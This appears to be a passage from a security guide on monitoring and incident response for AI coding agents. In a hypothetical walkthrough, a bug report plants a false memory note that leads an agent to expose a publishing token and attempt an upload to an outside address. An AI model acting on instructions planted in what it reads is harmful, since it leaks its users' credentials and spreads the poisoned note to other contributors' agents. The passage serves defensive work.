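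*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that a complete log reveals a harmful sequence of permitted actions only to reviewers willing to reconstruct it.

### What ordinary security software can see

Many companies already run endpoint security software, which monitors employees' computers for hostile programs. It typically records which programs start, which files they access and which addresses they contact. If a deceived agent starts an unfamiliar program that reads saved logins and contacts an unknown server, this software has a fair chance of detecting it. The program in Tenet's Sentry demonstration would have left traces of this kind.

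The same software has trouble distinguishing an attack from an agent's normal work. Coding agents start compilers, run newly written programs and install packages from the internet, all with the developer's permissions, so an alarm for each unfamiliar program would go off constantly.

Endpoint software also has no record of the text that led the agent to act. A false note in the agent's memory looks like any small change to a text file, and a leak through GitHub looks like the hundreds of other encrypted connections to GitHub that day. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the software on the developer's laptop may record only a browser window.

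Endpoint records and agent logs are most useful together. Endpoint software can show that a program contacted a strange address at 10:42, and the agent's log can show which tool call started the program and what the agent had read beforehand. Matching them requires accurate clocks and a session identifier in both records, which a team has to set up before an incident.

### One alert, from first sign to clean-up

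A hypothetical example shows how the records fit together. Mira asks her agent to fix a typo on the calendar's settings page. At 10:42, the network gate blocks a connection from the agent's sandbox to an address that isn't on her list of allowed addresses.

One refused connection usually isn't a sign of an attack, since agents follow dead links and try new package sites. But the log shows that the agent was trying to upload a file, which correcting a spelling mistake doesn't require. Mira stops the session and, before changing anything, copies the transcript, the agent's notes and the gate's log.

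Mira deals with the credentials next, because a thief could already be using them. The session had one token for reading the bug tracker and another for publishing test versions of the calendar. The gate stopped the upload, but the transcript shows that the agent had printed the publishing token a minute earlier. She revokes both tokens and checks that they no longer work, since Cline's developers left one valid. She then looks through the publishing service's records for anything she didn't do and finds nothing.

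Then she works backwards from the strange address in the blocked call's arguments to find where it first appeared. It was in the notes that the agent loaded at the start, not in anything it fetched that morning. The notes claimed that the project sends its diagnostic files to that address. The record of memory changes shows that the agent saved this note in a session eleven days earlier, just after reading a bug report from a new account.

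The report's author has since edited it in the tracker, so it now looks harmless. The saved copy still contains the false claim about diagnostic files. Without that copy, Mira would have had no way to connect the suspicious note to the report.

Mira then works forwards from the same report and finds that four other sessions have loaded the note since then. None tried to contact the address, but one copied the claim into the project's instruction file, where other contributors' agents would read it. Deleting only the original note would leave this copy in place, so she restores both files to their versions from before the report and adds back by hand the later notes she can confirm.

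She doesn't resume the interrupted session, because its context still contains the false claim. She hides the report, tells the tracker's host about the account, and warns the other contributors to check their agents' notes and replace any credentials those agents could reach. Then she gives the spelling correction to a fresh session, which finishes it without contacting anyone. From then on, sessions that read new bug reports can't save notes until she has read them.
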